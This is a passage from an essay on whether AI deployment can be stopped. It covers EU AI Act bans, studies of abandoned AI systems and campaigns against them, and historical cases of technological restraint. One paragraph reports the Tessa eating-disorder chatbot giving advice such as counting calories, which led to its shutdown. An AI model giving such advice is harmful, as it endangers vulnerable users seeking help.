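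Companies can move their activities elsewhere, though, as Uber did. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company wouldn't apply for a testing permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian there, Elaine Herzberg. California's rule had moved the risk to people in another state. But Uber had obtained a California permit by March 2017, so its departure was partly a bargaining position.

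The best evidence on how restrictions affect research comes from outside AI. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later estimated that American output in the field fell 35% to 40% below expected levels. Most of the shortfall came in the first few years, and researchers at leading universities and those with foreign collaborators drove the recovery. So a restriction can reduce a country's research output, at least for a while. An outright ban might have had a larger effect, since Bush only limited funding.

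How much it matters if a ban drives AI suppliers abroad depends on where the harm occurs. If every supplier of emotion recognition left Europe, Article 5 of the EU AI Act would still protect European call-centre workers, because it applies where they work. An employer could move the call centre itself, but wages surely matter more to that decision than mood-scoring software. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers Europeans wherever its developer is, so national bans are much weaker against it and relocation is a serious objection to them.

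Some of the people who would be regulated have drawn the same conclusion. The Office of Rep. Whitesides reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an *international* effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. They did not yet ask for an actual slowdown.

### Bans that go out of date

The European Commission has to review the list of prohibited practices every year, and its first review supports the complaint that bans date quickly. In May 2025 it consulted member states, and most of those present saw no need to change the list. Fourteen months later the EU had added two bans, because systems that generate intimate images and child abuse material had spread widely. One member state had suggested a further ban, on AI systems intended to develop or distribute harmful malware. The Commission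 thought other laws seemed to cover the problem but decided to keep watching it.

Legislators responded fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act, and the new bans took effect about a year later. Still, a year is a long time for someone whose classmates have the app. A government could respond sooner if officials could extend the list of bans themselves, as the Commission can with the act's list of high-risk uses, but Article 5 can change only through new legislation.

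The slowness of lawmaking also protects the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, because the Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree in public to remove one. Google, by contrast, removed its list of excluded applications by updating a web page.

A ban can also outlast some of the reasons for it. If software could read emotions accurately, unreliability would no longer be a reason to ban it at work. The other reason, employers' power over their staff, would become stronger, because employees could no longer hope that the software was wrong about them.

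## How often AI systems and other technologies are actually stopped

Axon gave up its plan to station Taser drones in schools, and Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using MiDAS. A few cases like these wouldn't disprove the belief that deployment can't be prevented, since someone who holds it could call them exceptions. Three groups of researchers have collected larger numbers of examples of stopped AI systems, and others have looked for similar cases in the history of technology.

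### Abandoned AI systems in a public database and a survey

Chappidi and Singh started with the possible causes. They reviewed about 160 sources, including academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and sorted the reasons for not building or abandoning an AI system into six categories:

- ethical concerns, such as discrimination or lost jobs
- stakeholder feedback, including protests by users or employees
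- development problems, such as missing data or a model that performs badly
- legal and regulatory concerns
- organisational dynamics, such as a change of priorities
- a lack of money, time, computing power or expertise

They then looked for cases in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched its records of organisations' responses for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", and found 143 entries. They removed 52 that weren't really about an AI system, or where the organisation had only changed the system or had later brought it back. Of the remaining 91 systems, organisations had abandoned 77 (85%) after deployment.

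Their other source was a survey of 28 people who build, manage or oversee AI systems. Respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, only one of them at the deployment stage. They also described five that they thought should have been abandoned but were not.

| Cause (a case can have several) | Database cases, out of 91 | Survey cases, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
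| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | 38 | 1 |
| Development problems | 26 | 14 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 | 9 |

The database figures here come from the paper's text. Its summary table gives slightly different ones: 45 for stakeholder feedback, 37 for legal concerns, 23 for development problems and 10 for organisational dynamics. The survey figures come from that table because the text doesn't give them. With either set of database figures, ethical concerns contributed to about nine in ten database cases, compared with fewer than two in ten survey cases.

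The two sources differ so much because they pick up different kinds of failure. Imagine that companies propose 1,000 AI systems. They drop 600 before launch, nearly all because the data is poor or the money runs out. They launch the other 400, of which 40 cause a public scandal, and they withdraw ten of those. An incident database would contain only the ten, all abandoned after deployment and nearly all with an ethical complaint attached. A survey of developers would mostly turn up the 600. Both would be accurate, but neither would show that 61% of the proposals were stopped. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

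The survey has its own biases. Chappidi and Singh recruited volunteers through professional networks, and people may find it easier to say that a project ran out of time than that it would have discriminated. All three survey cases with ethical concerns were among the 12 abandoned systems, but three cases are too few to show that such concerns usually stop a project, and ethics may not have decided any of them. One team had worried about discrimination and privacy in a system for spotting fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuses. The team also had no good way to measure what it was trying to predict, which could have ended the project by itself.

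Most of the practitioners knew of no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. Their organisations did decide against building some, but for ordinary business reasons. A company that finds it unrealistic to drop a system on ethical grounds may therefore regularly drop systems on other grounds. Chappidi and Singh suggest making use of this, for example by having teams estimate a system's maintenance costs early. That might well stop a bad system that is also expensive, but it won't help with one that is cheap to run and profitable, which is the kind companies would most like to call inevitable.

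### How campaigns stop a system

Most of the systems in the database had already reached the public, so somebody had to get them withdrawn. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to do this. By the time they wrote, 24 of the systems had been abandoned and 16 were still in use. They divided the process into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing:

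1. Discovery: people learn that the system exists, or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence, for example by testing the system or requesting public records.
3. Dissemination: they take their concerns to a wider audience.
4. Dialogue: the system's owner responds, or tries not to.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair the system, abandon it or leave it alone.
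6. Death: the owner winds the system down, and people it harmed may seek redress.

Pittsburgh's city council banned predictive policing in September 2020, more than three years after the city began testing software that predicted where crimes would happen. The test started in February 2017, without residents being told. They could first learn of it in October 2018, when the researchers who had built the software published a paper. Students at Carnegie Mellon, the researchers' university, requested public records and found that nobody had meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods concerned. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, the students' petition gathered 3,600 signatures, and the city replied that the pilot had ended.

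The National Eating Disorders Association in the US decided to shut down its chatbot, Tessa, about a week after criticism began. In May 2023 NPR reported that the association was dismissing its helpline staff, who had voted to form a union, and would send people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots of the chatbot giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as to count calories. An association official accused her of lying. Two days after the post, the association said it would shut Tessa down.

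Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were commonly stopped sooner than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. Anyone could open the Tessa chatbot and see what it said, but people in Pittsburgh had no way of knowing that software was helping to direct the police. A chatbot is also easy to switch off, whereas an agency that stops using an algorithm to allocate home care has to find another way to allocate it, perhaps by training people to do the assessments.

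Lawsuits took longer than other ways of stopping a system. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they won a settlement. Early notice can make a lawsuit unnecessary. Missouri published its plan for a similar algorithm before using it, and legal aid groups worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients. Some owners who gave such notice dropped the system before it harmed anyone.

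A system's owner can also end a campaign against it by fixing it. Jordan's government used an algorithm to decide which families received cash assistance and how much. After complaints that the amounts were arbitrary, the government stopped using the algorithm to set the amounts but still used it to decide who was eligible.

Most owners who abandoned a system did so without a court or legislature forcing them to, but few publicly explained why. Johnson and colleagues, who worked from public documents, suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts also played a part. So even in this collection of campaigns about harm, it is often unclear how much the harm influenced the owners' decisions.

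### Why governments cancel systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), which covers only governments, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The research was done mostly in 2020. Governments stopped 31 of the systems after they were in use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoria imposed in advance, mostly on face recognition, though police in some of those places may already have tried it.

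The most common reason for stopping a system was that it didn't work well enough, which influenced 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Governments' own concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination contributed to only 13.

This seems to conflict with the incident database, where ethical concerns dominate, but the categories overlap. Australia's "robodebt" scheme automatically matched records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It wrongly accused thousands, who then had to prove that they owed nothing. That made the system both ineffective, as a government might describe it, and unjust, as a campaigner would. The scheme ran for about three years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

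Some systems were cancelled without a scandal. In a rare documented case of a review helping to stop deployment, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and their review informed its decision not to adopt it.

If half of these systems were stopped partly because they worked badly, the record from 2020 may not apply to better ones. AI has improved a lot since then. Poor performance has probably stopped many systems that people also had moral reasons to oppose, and that obstacle can disappear, as it may have for Axon's body cameras.

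### Reincarnation

A stopped system may come back. Johnson and colleagues call this *reincarnation*, and their main example is PredPol, which sold crime prediction software to American police. The company still had dozens of contracts after cities such as Palo Alto ended theirs. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software, the company rebranded as Geolitica and dropped the word "predictive" from its slogan. SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and kept maintaining versions of the software.

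A government or organisation can also revive a system it has stopped. According to Chappidi and Singh, Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and then, years later, appointed a new board to oversee it. Many of the practitioners in their survey expected to revisit abandoned projects if they had more time or staff. Three said it was easier or cheaper to buy a tool or pay someone else to build one, so their staff may have ended up using much the same kind of AI from another supplier.

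Researchers disagree on whether a technology counts as abandoned when it has been withdrawn from only some places. Chappidi and Singh left out partial retreats such as Uber's from Tempe, while Johnson and colleagues counted PredPol as abandoned because at least one city had dropped it. PredPol would count as still in use under Chappidi and Singh's stricter rule, and Uber's programme would count as abandoned under the looser one.

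Reincarnation supports part of the replacement argument, since a supplier that loses one customer can often find another. But a city that drops the software still protects its own residents from it. How long that protection lasts depends partly on what the city refused. If it only cancels a contract, a new company can offer the same kind of software under another name. Pittsburgh banned predictive policing itself, so changing suppliers wouldn't get around the ban.

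Suppliers may also have little reason to change. When a court ruled against Arkansas over an algorithm that had severely cut disabled people's care, the state had to pay three of those people $460,000 in a settlement. The organisation that developed the algorithm paid none of this and could still offer the algorithm elsewhere.

### Restraint in other technologies

A defender of inevitability might reply that AI spreads even when particular systems fail. Older technologies test this claim better because people have had longer to adopt them.

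Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that governments and companies have often delayed or dropped technologies that many people at the time considered inevitable. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that spread radioactive dust, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. His longer list has about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more analysis.

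Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. The delay happened even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year and nobody was campaigning against penicillin.

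These examples are evidence against the idea that every useful technology arrives as soon as it can, but not all of them show that people can refuse a technology on ethical grounds. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries are an obvious alternative explanation. To learn whether ethical objections can stop a technology, we have to separate their effects from those of law, cost and weak demand. Four cases allow at least a rough attempt.

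**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might create a dangerous microbe. Leading researchers organised a moratorium in 1974. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, they replaced it with guidelines that let research resume but prohibited certain experiments. Concern about safety was the main cause of the pause. No law required it, and neither cost nor weak demand explains it, since the scientists were eager to continue. By 1982 genetically engineered bacteria were producing insulin for patients. The case is good evidence that a profession can agree to stop for a time.

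**Human cloning and gene editing.** Grace notes that countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement between them. Many people find it repugnant and many countries prohibit it, but there is also little demand for clones, and cloning other mammals has often produced unhealthy animals. Because all of these factors discourage cloning, it is impossible to say which would have been enough alone. Gene editing is a harder test of restraint because many parents would like to spare a child a disease. Restraint failed at least once, when a Chinese scientist used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became babies, and China imprisoned him.

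Italy banned nuclear power outright. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. The high costs that might now seem to have stopped the industry were partly a result of restraint. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of a plant by a steady fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. Public opposition and regulation then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. AI Impacts estimates that some countries have lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by limiting nuclear power, and thinks that public support for the current safety rules is "gravely mistaken".

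Human challenge trials test a vaccine quickly by deliberately infecting volunteers. They might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. The main cause was medical ethics, enforced by review boards. Board members can expect blame if they approve a trial that goes wrong, but hardly any if they block one that would have saved lives. Weak demand from drug companies may also have contributed, because finishing a month earlier might not have earned them much more. The restraint was never total, since researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018.

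The last two cases show that societies can hold back a technology worth billions of dollars. But they are hard to treat as successes, because the restraint did terrible harm and may have been a mistake.

Restraint has also failed outright. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly ran a large programme to develop them. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began, but nine countries have the bomb. Norms can also weaken quickly, as happened with research on cooling the planet, the subject of SPICE. Climate scientists long treated this research as taboo, but after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

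### Why there is no success rate

These records do not give a consistent rate of abandonment. The 91 abandoned systems are 4% of the 2,109 database entries. Chappidi and Singh's practitioners described 40 systems, including 23 that they considered suitable to build, and organisations abandoned 12 of the 40, or 30%. Johnson and colleagues' figure of 24 out of 40 is 60%.

None of these figures measures how likely an attempt to stop a system is to succeed. The database contains incidents, and in many of them nobody demanded that a system be withdrawn. The practitioners chose which projects to describe. Johnson and colleagues picked well-documented campaigns from different fields, and stopped adding cases when they no longer learned anything new from them. The collections also overlap, so adding them up would count some systems twice. For example, the Dutch welfare fraud detector SyRI appears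 in both Johnson's and Redden's.

The historical lists have the same problem more severely. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Because it includes only cases where restraint succeeded, the success rate calculated from them would be 100%. A companion page, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, lists three cases that AI Impacts researchers had investigated and about a dozen more that they considered only plausible.

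People can also underestimate how often technologies are stopped. Maas argues that people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop but forget the ones that nobody built. When they hear of an unbuilt technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked. Abandoned AI products are probably overlooked too, since companies have little reason to announce that they dropped them.

To calculate a rate, researchers would need to follow a set of proposals from the start and record which ones people tried to stop and what happened to each. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of the automated systems that governments use. If agencies also had to register systems when they first proposed them, the registers would provide much of this information, at least for the public sector. A high rate wouldn't necessarily be good, because some of the stopped systems would have been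 worth having.

### A product, a use and a whole technology

The records don't show how often systems are stopped, but they do disprove the claim that nobody can prevent a particular product from being deployed. Governments, charities and companies have stopped dozens of systems, including many already in use, and leading AI developers held back models in 2026 while their rivals kept releasing theirs. A company may still have good reasons to launch a product such as Name Tag, but it can't truthfully say it has no alternative.

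Stopping a *use* is harder, because every supplier and customer has to comply, and it has usually required a court or a legislature. A Dutch court ended the use of SyRI in 2020, and Redden and colleagues found 13 American cities that had banned face recognition, typically after years of campaigning. These decisions apply only within their jurisdictions, and a later council can reverse a city's ban.

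Some whole technologies have been delayed for a long time or partly restrained, but there are very few clear cases of one being permanently refused. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas identifies conditions that seem to have helped restrain technologies in the past, including a long and uncertain path to a result with no profitable products along the way, control by one institution, and public aversion. He thought in 2022 that these were missing or weaker for AI. AI development certainly produces profitable products along the way now, with companies earning billions of dollars from each stage of their work.

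AI Impacts gives two reasons why AI may be harder to restrain than nuclear power. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant while it is being built, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look like any other. The risks of nuclear power also grow roughly with the number of plants, so halving the number removes about half the risk. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, limiting AI only as much as nuclear power has been limited wouldn't be enough.

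Delay is a more realistic aim than permanent refusal. Limits on building reactors slowed the development of reactor technology for decades, because engineers learn by building. Limits on selling AI might have less effect, since a company can keep improving a model that only its staff use.
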